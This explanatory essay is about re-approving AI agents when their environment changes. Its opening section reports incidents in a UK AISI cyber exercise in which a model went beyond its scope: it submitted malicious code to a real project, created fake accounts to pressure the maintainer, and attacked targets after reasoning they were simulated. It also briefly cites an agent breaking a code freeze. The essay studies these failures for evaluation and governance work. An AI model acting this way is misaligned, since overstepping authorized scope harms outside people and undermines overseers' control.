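The false statement may not be the whole explanation. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran its own capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. The exercise wasn't designed to test how models behave without the false statement, but it came close to doing so. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

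According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute had not told the models to avoid the internet, so its set-up also had a gap. Its exercise was different from Anthropic's tests, so the two are only loosely comparable. Still, the institute's test shows that Mythos 5 could attack outsiders without first being told that it had no internet access.

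In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied simulated copies of the institute's exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less marked results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This goes a little further than Anthropic, which finds such conduct less worrying if the test gave the model good reason to think the situation was fake.

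The institute's work is the best outside support for the September diagnosis, although it concerns a separate incident. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its own four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. METR doesn't seem to have published any findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, gives METR's view of Anthropic's August report, but the reviewers worked from that report alone and did not investigate the incidents.

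### Claims and instructions in a prompt

In its August guidance for organizations that test its unreleased models, Anthropic recommends writing boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The prompts in the incidents instead contained the claim "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the model turns out to have internet access, which would make the claim false.

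An agent that reads the claim and then reaches a website can conclude either that the claim is wrong or that the website is part of a simulation. The second conclusion is consistent with the claim and lets the agent continue its task. An agent that reads the instruction doesn't have to decide whether the website is real, because it should leave the website alone either way.

An instruction also makes blame easier to assign. In the requirements engineers' terms, the claim is an environmental assumption and the instruction is part of the specification. The open connection made Anthropic's assumption false, but the models broke no explicit rule by using the connection. If the prompts had contained the instruction, the models would clearly have disobeyed it the first time they used the internet.

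The refund shop could use the same distinction. Its agent's prompt might include the statement that the payment system rejects any sum above 100 euros. When the finance team raises the limit, the statement becomes false and no longer gives the agent a reason to hold back a payment of 150 euros. An instruction to send every refund claim above 100 euros to the staff would still apply after the change.

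Anthropic's reruns suggest that instructions help, but less as the model keeps working. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. These reruns began close to harmful actions, when the model had already settled on a course of action, so the same instruction might work better in a prompt that the model reads before it starts. The most direct test would be to rerun a whole incident with only that sentence reworded, but nobody has reported doing this.

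Even though the simulated exercise specified what was in scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In its guidance, Anthropic therefore also asks testers to verify before every evaluation that the network is sealed, check that the task can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen.

Instructions can also go out of date, as the shop's refund rule did when its managers switched to replacements. Rewording the prompt protects the shop when a fact about its systems changes, but somebody still has to edit the instruction when the managers change what they want.

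## Detecting change and approving an agent again

An approval can go out of date, just as a prompt can. The shop approved its refund agent to work with one courier's codes, one refund rule, a read-only database account and a reviewer who opened the order records. The agent will keep running if any of these changes, so the shop has to detect the change itself. It can watch the agent's results, check the facts the agent depends on, or test the agent again whenever the shop knowingly changes something.

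### Watching the results

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed a rule for telling a real rise in a system's error rate from bad luck. Their Drift Detection Method takes one case at a time. The system gives its answer, somebody supplies the correct one, and the method updates p, the share of wrong answers so far. After i cases, the standard deviation of that share, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

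s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

The method stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when their sum was lowest. It signals a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, and drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min.

Suppose the refund agent's best record is 20 wrong payments in its first 1,000, or 2%. Then s_min is √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000) = 0.0044, so the warning comes when p + s reaches 2.9% and the alarm when it reaches 3.3%. After the database migration, about two payments in three are wrong. If the shop knew immediately whether each payment was correct, the ninth wrong payment after the migration would set off the alarm, in little more than a day.

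A small rise takes much longer to detect, because p is an average over the whole record. If the share of wrong payments only doubled, to 4%, the alarm would take roughly 900 more payments to go off, or about nine months at 100 payments a month.

Gama and colleagues built the method for systems that learn. After an alarm, the system learns a new model from the cases since the warning. If the error rate falls back before reaching the alarm level, they count the warning as false. On one of their eight artificial data sets, the method cut a neural network's final error rate from 35% to 0.2%, but it hardly helped the simplest of their three learning algorithms. On real prices from the Australian electricity market, the method predicted the last day as well as a model trained on the best of 134 periods, which they could pick only with hindsight. It also raised no alarm on census data from a single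 point in time, where nothing should have drifted. The shop doesn't retrain its agent, but staff could still use a warning to decide which payments to check first.

All this depends on somebody supplying the correct answers, and most customers whom the shop pays by mistake don't report it. Suppose 2 of the 202 customers who receive wrong payments in the first month report them, and the shop assumes that unreported payments were correct. Its records now show 22 errors in 1,300 payments. The error rate seems to have fallen from 2.0% to 1.7%, so the method stores 1.7% as the best rate so far.

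The shop can still detect the problem when feedback arrives late, but it loses more money first. If it found out only six weeks after each payment whether that payment was correct, it would make about 300 wrong payments, worth around 18,000 euros, before the first one showed up in its error rate.

The shop could get some of the missing answers by telephoning 20 of the customers it paid each month, chosen at random, at a total cost of 360 euros. Before the migration, it would usually find no mistakes, and afterwards about 13 if everyone were honest. Some customers will falsely say they never received their parcel, so the true number could be higher than the calls suggest.

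### Watching the assumptions

An organization can check the facts an agent depends on without waiting for correct answers. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for skills, the written procedures that many coding agents follow for jobs such as setting up a server. A skill mentions web addresses, software versions and settings that other people may change. Many of these changes are harmless. For example, a new version number matters if the skill installs that version, but not if the number appears only in a comment.

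Their tool, SkillGuard, therefore sorts the mentions before it checks them. It first searches the skill for 15 kinds of pattern, such as web addresses and version numbers. A language model then adds assumptions that are harder to find, such as the expected format of a reply, and labels each one as operational or incidental. This usually produces 15 to 40 records, each with a value and the passage it came from. SkillGuard then checks only the operational ones, against a list of known changes or live sources such as software registries. Fan and colleagues call these records contracts. In the requirements engineers' terms, each operational record is an environmental assumption that a program can check.

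DriftBench tests the tool on 880 before-and-after pairs. In 174 pairs, a language model invented a change that would break the skill, and another 107 contain real changes from public registries and change logs. The other 599 test whether the tool raises false alarms. Of these, 49 contain no change, 300 change only the formatting, and 250 change a value that doesn't matter, such as a version number in a comment. People checked 176 of the pairs and corrected details in 14, but found none wrongly labeled as harmful or harmless.

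SkillGuard found 76% of the harmful changes with the best of five language models and 24% with the weakest. It raised no false alarms on the 599 harmless pairs. A monitor that checked every address and version, whatever its role, found 30% of the harmful changes and raised false alarms on 40% of the harmless ones. Simulated trial runs of the skills found all the harmful changes, but in practice that would require an environment in which every skill can run.

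In that test, SkillGuard was given the list of changes and only had to identify which ones mattered. In a harder test on 49 real skills, it had to find the changes too. Fan and colleagues had already established that 22 of the skills were out of date. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, including 12 of those 22, and missed the other 10. Fan and colleagues later decided that the other two flagged skills were also out of date, but kept the original count. An alarm from this tool is therefore worth acting on, but the absence of one is weak evidence that a procedure still works.

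Identifying the assumption that failed also makes a skill easier to repair. When a language model was told only that a skill was out of date, it fixed 10% of the skills in one attempt. When it was shown the failed assumption, it fixed 78%. But repairing a skill changes the agent, so the organization then has to approve a different agent from the one it tested.

A similar tool would find the order-status field and the value "not delivered" in the refund agent's prompt. The migration left both in place, so the tool would report no problem. The assumption that failed was that a courier had recorded a failed delivery. Someone who knows the shop could write this as "every order marked 'not delivered' has a courier scan", and a program could check it every night. A tool that reads only the prompt couldn't extract the read-only account at all, because the prompt doesn't mention it.

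### Testing again after a known change

The shop doesn't need a detector for changes it makes on purpose, but it does need to know what the agent should now do. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* proposes an acceptance contract, a written and dated standard that an agent must meet in its new circumstances. The contract lists required tests, rules that allow no exceptions, minimum quality levels, authorized users and cost limits. The people responsible finalize it before they start adjusting the agent, so that nobody can lower the standard to fit the result.

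They also sort every requirement by whether the organization wants to preserve, transform, add or retire it. Suppose the shop decides to replace lost parcels instead of refunding them. It would preserve the rule that a human reviews each case, transform "pay for the lost parcel" into "send another", add a check that the item is in stock, and retire the message confirming a payment. Retiring a requirement needs authorization, so an obligation can't disappear just because somebody forgot it.

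Without this sorting, a retest could do harm. If the shop reused last year's tests, which treat a refund as the right response to a lost parcel, the unchanged agent would pass and an agent that correctly sent replacements would fail.

Each test has one of four results: pass, fail, unknown or not run. Neither missing evidence nor a reply from a simulated tool counts as a pass. This matters after the migration because the agent would do as well as ever on old claims and a saved copy of the old database. To find the fault, staff would have to test it on current orders for parcels whose fate they know.

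The contract also compares each version's quality with one fixed reference, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed. The accountant who gradually accepted more wrong payments compared each month only with the one before.

The evidence for acceptance contracts is thin. The paper proposes controlled experiments but reports only small audits, none of which tests the whole procedure. The audits do show how a single score can mislead. On 100 requests, a new agent gave 79 correct answers, compared with 75 for the agent it replaced, but it failed 3 requests that the old one had handled. In a set of 60 artificial financial reports, 5 had acceptable numbers but broke the reporting contract. In a web-shopping test, a usage quota cut off 132 of 171 attempts, so the agent succeeded in 16% of all attempts but 69% of those that ran.

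An agent's test results can also change by chance. The paper cites a study by Liu and Han in which typically 13% of results on difficult coding tasks switched between pass and fail when the researchers reran the same agent with nothing changed. Refund claims are easier, so results on them probably vary less. But if they varied as much, and the shop tested the same 100 claims once before a change and once after, about 13 results would differ even if the change had no effect. Repeating some tests in the old conditions would show how much difference to expect from chance.

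### What each method would catch at the shop

| Change | Watching results | Watching assumptions | Testing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database migration | Yes, if staff check a sample of payments with customers | Yes, if the list says that every mark needs a courier scan | Yes, with current orders |
| Replacements instead of refunds | Only if staff judge payments by the new rule | Yes, if the list names the returns policy in force | Yes, with revised tests |
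| Write access to the database | Only after a deletion | Yes, by comparing access rights with the approved ones | Yes, if the test includes the access rights |
| Inattentive reviewer | No, if the shop counts the errors that reviewers report | Only if somebody measures attention | No, because there is no known change to prompt a test |

The wider permission is the easiest change to detect, because a program can compare the account's permissions with the approved list every day. This check needs no language model or set of correct answers. Running the agent on sample claims would be a poor substitute, because the agent rarely attempts a deletion.

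Retesting works best for the new refund rule, because the managers who wrote it know when it takes effect and what the correct answer now is. It works for the migration only if the database team knows that an agent reads the order records, or if somebody else hears about the team's plans.

Nobody decided that the reviewer should become less attentive, and the lapse has no specific start date. The shop could measure the reviewer's attention by adding 20 deliberately wrong drafts to the queue each month, with their payments blocked, and counting how many the reviewer stops. This takes some of the reviewer's time, and it stops working if the reviewer learns to recognize the planted drafts.

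### When the law requires another review

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on when a change requires a new approval, but they cover only high-risk systems, which include AI used in recruitment, education and law enforcement, and AI in some regulated products. The rules probably wouldn't cover a refund agent. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

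The EU AI Act requires a new assessment mainly after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change "to an AI system" that the provider (the company that supplies the system) did not foresee or plan in its first assessment and that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A change to the system's intended purpose also counts. In either case, the law treats the system as a new one. Recital 128, which explains the rule, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

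An unchanged agent with a new courier doesn't fit this definition, because the courier isn't part of the AI system. Nor, on a plain reading, do the refund rule and the reviewer's habits. Wider access is less clear. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, suggests that official guidelines should treat new tools and data sources as changes that may affect compliance. The paper also suggests a category for organizational changes, including changes to human oversight. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026, so this is only a proposal. (The paper belongs to a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, though Schnurr alone is responsible for its views.)

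Schnurr's hospital example shows the gap. One AI system gives each surgical patient a risk score, and another uses the score to set the sensitivity of its alerts after the operation. The first system's supplier improves the score in a way that the system's original assessment allowed for. The second system's alerts may then get worse, although nobody has changed that system. Patients may be less safe, but neither system needs a new assessment because neither has had a substantial modification.

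An organization's own decision most clearly triggers a new assessment when it changes a system's purpose. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs, then adds staff records and video analysis and uses it to judge employees for promotion. The new purpose can be enough even without the added data. The retailer would also take on the legal duties of a provider. But it's unclear whether using the system for every job the retailer advertises, or lowering the score applicants need to be shortlisted, would count as a change of purpose.

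Splitting the work among agents may not avoid the rules. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems cover agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

Other duties apply whether or not the system has changed. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system, assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and ensure any input data they control is relevant and representative. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it. If the refund agent were high-risk, the faulty migration and the inattentive reviewer might both breach these duties. But the shop would have to notice the problem first, and Article 26 doesn't require it to have the agent approved again.

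Article 27 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a review when the organization changes. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services and some other deployers must assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before they first use it. The assessment also describes the deployer's own processes and its human oversight, and the deployer must update this information if it considers that any of it has changed. The duty therefore covers purely organizational changes, but the deployer judges whether they have occurred and does not have to test the system again.

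Article 72 also requires providers to collect and analyse data, some of which may come from deployers, on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. According to Recital 155, this monitoring should cover the system's interaction with other AI systems, devices and software where relevant. It could reveal the hospital's failing alerts, but it is less likely to reveal that a customer has halved its reviewing staff unless the customer tells the provider.

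The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device, and changes that follow the authorized plan then need no separate submission. But the plan covers what the manufacturer will do to the device, so it wouldn't prompt a review when a hospital replaces a laboratory test that the device relies on.

### Constant testing or expiry dates

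Since the law rarely forces a new approval after an organizational change, the shop has to choose its own schedule. Testing too often wastes money, and testing too rarely lets losses build up. Suppose a full retest costs 1,800 euros, the price of telephoning 100 customers, and always finds a fault if there is one. Suppose also that a change as harmful as the migration, which adds 12,000 euros a month in wrong payments, happens about once a year. If the shop tests every T months, such a change goes unnoticed for T/2 months on average. The expected cost per month is then

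1,800/T + (12,000/12) × T/2

Testing every week would cost about 7,900 euros a month, almost all of it for the tests, while testing once a year would cost about 6,150 a month, almost all of it in wrong payments. The cheapest interval is about two months, at 1,900 euros a month. If the change did a tenth of the damage, the cheapest interval would be six months. The shop can only guess at these figures in advance, but the calculation shows that one schedule won't suit every risk. Comparing access rights every day costs almost nothing, so the shop has no reason to wait for the full retest to do it.

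A schedule also depends on people keeping to it. If nobody runs the test, the agent keeps running. With an expiry date, the agent loses its approval unless somebody renews it. If the shop forgot, claims would go back to the staff, who could check them by telephone for about 1,800 euros a month. The shop would see that cost, which is much smaller than 12,000 euros in wrong payments. In a hospital, however, switching off an alert system because a form is late could be dangerous, so the expiry date should start a review while the system keeps running.

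Expiry dates can also limit permissions. If write access to the shop's database had expired after 30 days, the agent would have caused an average of 0.5 deletions at 1,000 runs a month, compared with an average of five over ten months. But the engineer had widened the account's permissions for another program, which would have stopped working on the same day. The engineer would probably have renewed the access without thinking about the agent. Giving the agent and the other program separate accounts would solve the problem better than any expiry date. People who have to renew access often may also start doing it out of habit.

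An expiry date also comes too late when a change happens early in the approval period. In Santos-Grueiro's example, somebody rewrote the script behind an approved command. If that had happened on the second day, even a one-week approval would not have expired in time. The approval should have ended when the script changed.

*Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* similarly recommends that each method an agent reuses should come with a statement of where it applies, the conditions under which it expires and an earlier version to return to. The paper doesn't test this advice, and nobody seems to have measured whether expiry conditions prevent more harm than regular retesting.

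The shop could still write its approval this way. It would list the agent's stated operating conditions (the circumstances for which it has tested and approved the agent), including the current courier, returns policy, payment limit and read-only account. The approval would end when any of these changed, or after six months at the latest. The six-month limit is there mainly because the reviewer's attention can fade even if none of these conditions change.

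## Whether alignment should be judged relative to the environment

If the refund agent was approved only for stated operating conditions, its approval ends on the day the new courier starts work. The shop then knows that it has to stop and reassess the agent. It still doesn't know whether the agent has become misaligned, or is as aligned as before but in an environment that doesn't suit it.

People who disagree about whether to judge alignment relative to the environment may mean different things by "alignment". According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), they often disagree about what they are trying to align, as well as what it should be aligned with. On the agent view, alignment is a property of the agent. On the deployment view, it is a property of the agent together with the tools, rules and people around it. On the conditional view, an agent is aligned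 under stated operating conditions, and its alignment includes how it responds when those conditions no longer hold.

### The agent view

The researcher Paul Christiano gave the agent view its best-known form in 2018. He defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what the person wants, an idea later called intent alignment. His example is an assistant who thinks the employer likes apples and buys some, when the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken but still aligned, because the assistant is trying to do what the employer wants. Learning more about the employer would make the assistant more useful without making the assistant more aligned.

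By this standard, the change of courier leaves the refund agent misinformed but doesn't change its alignment. The agent is still trying to refund people whose parcels never came, but it is now wrong about who they are.

A change in what the shop wants reveals more about the agent. Suppose the managers switch from refunds to replacements. An agent that is trying to do whatever the shop wants will start sending replacements once it is told the new rule, while an agent that is only trying to pay refunds will keep paying them if it can. The two behaved identically under the old rule, but by Christiano's definition only the first was aligned, and the new rule exposed the difference. So on the agent view, a change in the environment can mislead an aligned agent or expose a misaligned one, but it can't turn one into the other.

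This is useful for choosing a repair. Better information will correct an agent that means well, while it may only make a badly motivated agent more effective. The agent view also guards against hindsight. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that harmful outcomes can't by themselves establish misalignment, because almost any harm can be called unintended afterwards. He compares this with negligence law, where courts judge an action by what someone could have known at the time. In one of his examples, an AI system helps a drug company to improve a protein interaction, and a new pathogen that relies on a similar interaction appears later. The same help could now be dangerous, but the system did nothing wrong when it gave it. (Großmann doesn't conclude that we should test agents and relax. He thinks that no check on a model can settle its safety once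 and for all.)

The weakness of the agent view is that nobody can observe "trying" directly, and the line between a mistake and a bad motive can be blurred. Anthropic reversed its diagnosis of its 2026 test incidents partly because its models had read the evidence selectively, which falls somewhere between an honest mistake and open ill will. Christiano's definition makes the line harder to draw because he expects an aligned agent to use good judgement about when to ask. If a customer's letter plainly contradicts the order record and the agent pays without asking, we could call that either a mistake about the parcel or a failure to try.

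The agent view also leaves the shop's practical problem untouched. An aligned agent can cost it 12,000 euros a month.

### The deployment view

Vishwarupe and colleagues want evidence about alignment to come from the level at which people make claims about it. In their formula B = f(M, S, C), for model, scaffolding and context, their pair of medical advice systems gives a short argument:

f(M, S₁, C) ≠ f(M, S₂, C)

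S₁ and S₂ are the two wrappers around the same model, M. A test that examines only M has to give both systems the same score, so a hospital can't use the score to decide which one to trust. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this a problem of identifiability.

In the same study, two trained coders reviewed 16 well-known benchmarks and found none that scored whether a model's output helps the user check it. This gap matters at the shop, where drafts that are correct most of the time would not give the reviewer a reason to look unless they mentioned a problem such as a missing courier scan.

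Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a similar argument about safety. A phishing email looks like any other email. The harm is in the web page it links to, which the model never sees, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety make sense only in a specified context. Like the email writer, the refund agent can't see what makes its payment harmful, which is on a neighbour's doorstep.

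However, their essay is mainly about deliberate and careless misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts that some safety measures belong in the system or its context but argues that others belong in the model, and that blanket statements either way don't help.

### What the two deployments prove

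The medical pair shows that results depend on context, but the model may still have an alignment of its own. If two identical glasses are dropped and one is packed in foam, only the other breaks, even though both are equally fragile.

The formula allows for this. If we hold M fixed, f becomes a function of the other two variables, f_M(S, C), which gives the model's behaviour in every possible setting. The two medical systems are two values of this function. Someone who holds the agent view can say that alignment depends on the whole function, not on any one value. Suppose a model invents figures whenever nobody checks them, and a bank uses it in a department that checks everything. The model may behave perfectly there. The bank would still want to know how it behaves without checks before removing them, much as a clinic with a Therac-20 would have wanted to know about the software fault that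 the machine's protective circuits masked.

Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that properties of the model are genuine targets of evaluation, and limit their claim to what evidence about those properties can support. Their own experiment suggests that models differ in how much their surroundings can change them. They ran three models under four sets of instructions, ranging from a plain chatbot to a prompt that told the model to help users verify its answers, and had coders score 180 transcripts. On a scale from 0 to 2, the verification prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for helping users to check from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under every set of instructions, and Llama 4 Scout scored highest as a plain chatbot. If only context mattered, the same prompt should have had roughly the same effect on each model. The sample is small, at about 15 transcripts for each combination of model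 and instructions, but it is hard to attribute to chance that one model rose to the top of the scale while another didn't change.

For the courier problem, we can compare two shops with the same agent and the same 100 marked claims. One shop's courier uses "not delivered" properly, while the other's drivers use it for parcels they leave next door. The agent drafts the same 100 payments in both. If B means what the agent does, B is the same in both shops and only the results differ. To call one of these deployments misaligned, we have to count results as part of alignment. A shopkeeper could reasonably do that, but it brings back the hindsight problem Großmann describes. It also gives us little help in deciding who should fix the problem, since the whole arrangement is at fault, much as Leveson traces accidents to a system and not to one broken part.

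### Can something lose a property without changing?

To call an agent "aligned" is at least partly to describe what it would do in various situations, just as to call a glass "fragile" is to describe what it would do if someone dropped it. Philosophers call such properties dispositions, and they disagree about whether a thing can lose one without changing internally.

When the owner of a house changes the front door lock, the old key loses the power to open that door, though the key itself hasn't changed. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that two perfect duplicates can differ in them because their surroundings differ. Seungbae Park, in a reply to her, names Mark Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis among those who hold that all dispositions are intrinsic. A philosopher who agrees with them could say that the key can still turn any lock of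 a certain shape, as it always could, and that only the door has changed.

Both descriptions fit the refund agent. It is disposed to pay when the record reads "not delivered", and nothing the drivers do can change that. It was also disposed to pay people whose parcels were missing, but it lost that disposition when the drivers changed their habits. If "aligned" refers to the second kind of disposition, an unchanged agent can literally become misaligned.

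A sceptic may reply that this is hardly a change at all. An adult becomes shorter than a growing child while staying the same height, and nobody would examine the adult to find out why. Philosophers sometimes call this a mere Cambridge change, meaning a change only in how a thing compares or relates to something else. The sceptic is right to look for the cause outside the agent. Someone who hears that the refund agent "became misaligned" may spend a week on its prompt when the cause is in the drivers' van.

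But a merely relational change can affect what the unchanged party ought to do. Suppose the authorities lower the weight limit on a bridge from 20 tonnes to 15. An 18-tonne lorry that crossed lawfully yesterday can't cross today, though it weighs the same. The lorry doesn't need repair, but its driver needs to take another road, provided there is a sign at the bridge.

### The conditional view

On the conditional view, "this agent is aligned" means that the agent's conduct meets the requirement while the stated conditions hold, and that when they no longer hold, it stops, asks or hands the work to a person. Vishwarupe and colleagues partly take this view when they recommend that anyone who reports on alignment list the configurations that the evidence supports.

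The nearest published account of acceptable conditions is *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), which is about robots that keep learning after they are sold. Van Lier and colleagues think nobody can align such a robot completely, so it is better to ask which failures people can accept. They compare this to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the builders do, so the builders keep the platforms low and the ground soft.

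Residual risk is the potential harm that remains after every reasonable precaution. It is acceptable if it is limited, if it is justified to those who bear it, and if people can revise the judgement later. Whether it is limited depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it could reach and whether anyone can undo it. The judgement may need revising because the environment has changed. For example, playground slides that were once safe have begun to burn children on hot days as the climate warms, although nobody has altered them.

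The requirement of justification covers a harm that the shop's accounts would not show. The shop could cut its wrong payments by having the agent refuse every claim that raised the slightest doubt. Its losses would fall, but honest customers would have valid claims refused. Van Lier and colleagues would not accept the lower losses as sufficient justification.

They also ask a group of people who know the setting to match the robot to its context of use, meaning its environment and its role there. The group can approve the match, reject it, or first ask for changes to the robot or the surroundings. That resembles the shop's list of couriers, limits and access rights.

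The conditional view requires more of the agent than Van Lier and colleagues do, since they deliberately avoid making the machine responsible for judgement. They compare robots to animals, which people live with safely because they know roughly what a dog, for example, can and can't do and arrange the house to suit. Under the conditional view, people would still arrange the environment to suit the agent, but the agent would also have to notice when it had left that environment. Van Lier and colleagues' framework is also meant for robots, and they leave systems built on language models to later work.

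The shop can test whether the agent meets this extra demand before anything changes. It could give the agent 50 claims that name a courier who isn't on the approved list, and count how many it passes to the staff. If the agent pays all 50, it is misaligned on the conditional view even while the old courier is still making every delivery. On this view, alignment is relative to the environment but isn't a matter of luck, because how the agent would respond to a visible departure from its conditions is already a fact about the agent.

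The test covers only visible departures. If the old courier's own drivers start to misuse the code, the test doesn't cover it, because the name on the record stays the same.

### Does a relative standard excuse developers?

Developers might use the conditional view to avoid blame. Whenever an agent does harm, its developer can point to something that had changed. Developers could even write the conditions so narrowly that every failure falls outside them. For example, they could approve an agent only for couriers who never miscode a parcel, even though every courier sometimes does.

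Judging alignment by the agent alone can also give developers an excuse. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people cling to the idea of safety as a model property because it would keep accountability simple. A company would be liable only if its model broke a safety guarantee. They admit that responsibility becomes "extremely messy" once context is considered. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of harmful uses, since they profit from the good ones, but see no legal tool that would make them do so.

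The best reply to the objection is to divide the duties in advance. The developer states the conditions the agent is designed for, makes them wide enough for ordinary use, and builds an agent that responds properly when they no longer hold. The deployer, here the shop, maintains those conditions and tells the agent when they change. The agent follows what it is told and acts on what it can see. Its "duty" is only a standard for its conduct, so if it falls short, the developer must repair it or the shop must stop using it. Van Lier and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act already makes providers of high-risk systems judge the remaining risk under intended use and foreseeable misuse, so a developer would not be able to assume a courier who never errs.

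Who fell short then depends mostly on whether anyone told the agent about the change and whether the agent could have noticed it from its own inputs.

| | The agent could have noticed | The agent could not have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody told it | The agent should comply. If it doesn't, the developer has a fault to repair. | The agent should comply. The deployer answers for whether the message was true. |
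| Nobody told it | The deployer should have told it, and the agent should have stopped or asked. | The deployer answers for the harm, unless the developer failed to state the condition. |

Replit's agent belongs in the top row because Lemkin had told it about the code freeze many times. The runs in Santos-Grueiro's experiment that had no signal belong in the bottom row. A breach counts against the service if the agent had no way to find out, and partly against the agent if it could have reread a record.

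The courier case falls in the bottom right, but the shop didn't know about the codes either. The same two facts matter for the shop. The courier never told it what the drivers were doing, but the shop could probably have noticed, at least after the first month, by telephoning 20 customers a month for 360 euros. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the principle of the least cost avoider, which gives responsibility to whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Here that is clearly the shop. For the widened database access it is the engineer, who could have created a separate account in a few minutes.

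### How much should an agent notice?

The column headings in the grid look sharper than they are, because most evidence of a change is weak. Suppose again that it costs 18 euros to check a claim by telephone, that a wrong payment costs 60, and that a call always settles the matter. The agent should pass a claim to the staff when the expected loss from paying is larger than the cost of the call:

chance that the payment is wrong × 60 > 18

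That means a chance above 30%. In the month before the shop's database migration, 2% of marked claims were wrong, so the agent was right to pay without a call. In the month after it, about 67% were wrong because the new default had marked many delivered parcels "not delivered". If the agent had known this, it should have passed on every marked claim.

Suppose that, in the month before the migration, a customer mentions that the driver "always leaves things next door", and that this remark is ten times as common among customers whose parcels arrived as among those whose parcels didn't. The odds of a wrong payment rise from 2:98 to 20:98, or about a 17% chance. The agent should still pay, because a call would be worth its cost only if the remark were more than 21 times as common. If the parcel then turns out to be with the neighbour, the payment was wrong but the agent acted reasonably, which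 is the kind of case that Großmann wants to protect from hindsight.

A remark that appears in 30 letters in a week should be weighed differently from one that appears in a single letter, but the refund agent has no memory of earlier claims and can't see the pattern. The developer and the shop chose that design between them, so they can't fairly blame the agent for missing the pattern.

### What instructions leave out

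Even an agent that notices a change may have no instruction that covers it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares this with a problem economists and lawyers have studied for decades. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible situation, and nobody can write one. The drafters fail to think of some situations, find others too expensive to describe, and leave a few for later because they expect to know more by then. People who write instructions or rewards for an AI system leave gaps for the same reasons.

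Their example, taken from earlier work on AI safety, is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. After deployment, a vase appears in its path. The robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A person hired to move boxes would walk around the vase even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom add implied terms to every such contract. A worker who ignores those terms may have to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel ashamed.

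The robot's case is a simpler version of the refund agent's, because the robot stayed the same while the room changed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that no reward or instruction will be enough by itself, and that an agent has to draw on norms from outside it. The refund prompt doesn't cover a customer who writes, "It turned up at my neighbour's, but I'd like the money anyway." A clerk would know what to do, and a capable language model probably would too, since it was trained on a great deal of text about what people consider honest.

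They think an agent needs to be able to predict what the community around it would condemn, much as a newcomer picks up the customs of an office. They consider building in a fixed list of norms as hopeless as writing a complete contract. For example, nobody will care about the vase if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, unless the vase is sacred to those patients, in which case they may care very much.

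Implied terms fill gaps in instructions, but they don't supply missing facts. A worker who knows not to break things will still knock over a vase they can't see. The refund agent is in the same position because it can't see the courier's codes.

### When the organization changes for the worse

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want an agent to read a community's norms "whatever its content", which should worry us because those norms could require dishonesty. Suppose new managers take over a shop and rewrite the returns policy, which its AI agent looks up for every claim. The policy now requires staff to tell every customer that their parcel arrived, whether or not it did, because half of them will give up. The agent's weights, prompt, code and memory are unchanged. It reads the new policy, declines to send the false message and passes the claims to the staff with a note explaining why.

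The agent is misaligned if the standard is what the managers want. It is also misaligned on the agent view, as Christiano states it, as long as the managers are the people it serves, and on the deployment view if the organization alone sets the requirement. But by the standard of the customers, or of the law on fraud, the agent is the only part of the shop that still works properly. Calling an agent misaligned therefore requires specifying with whom, and an environment that has gone bad can't be the only standard.

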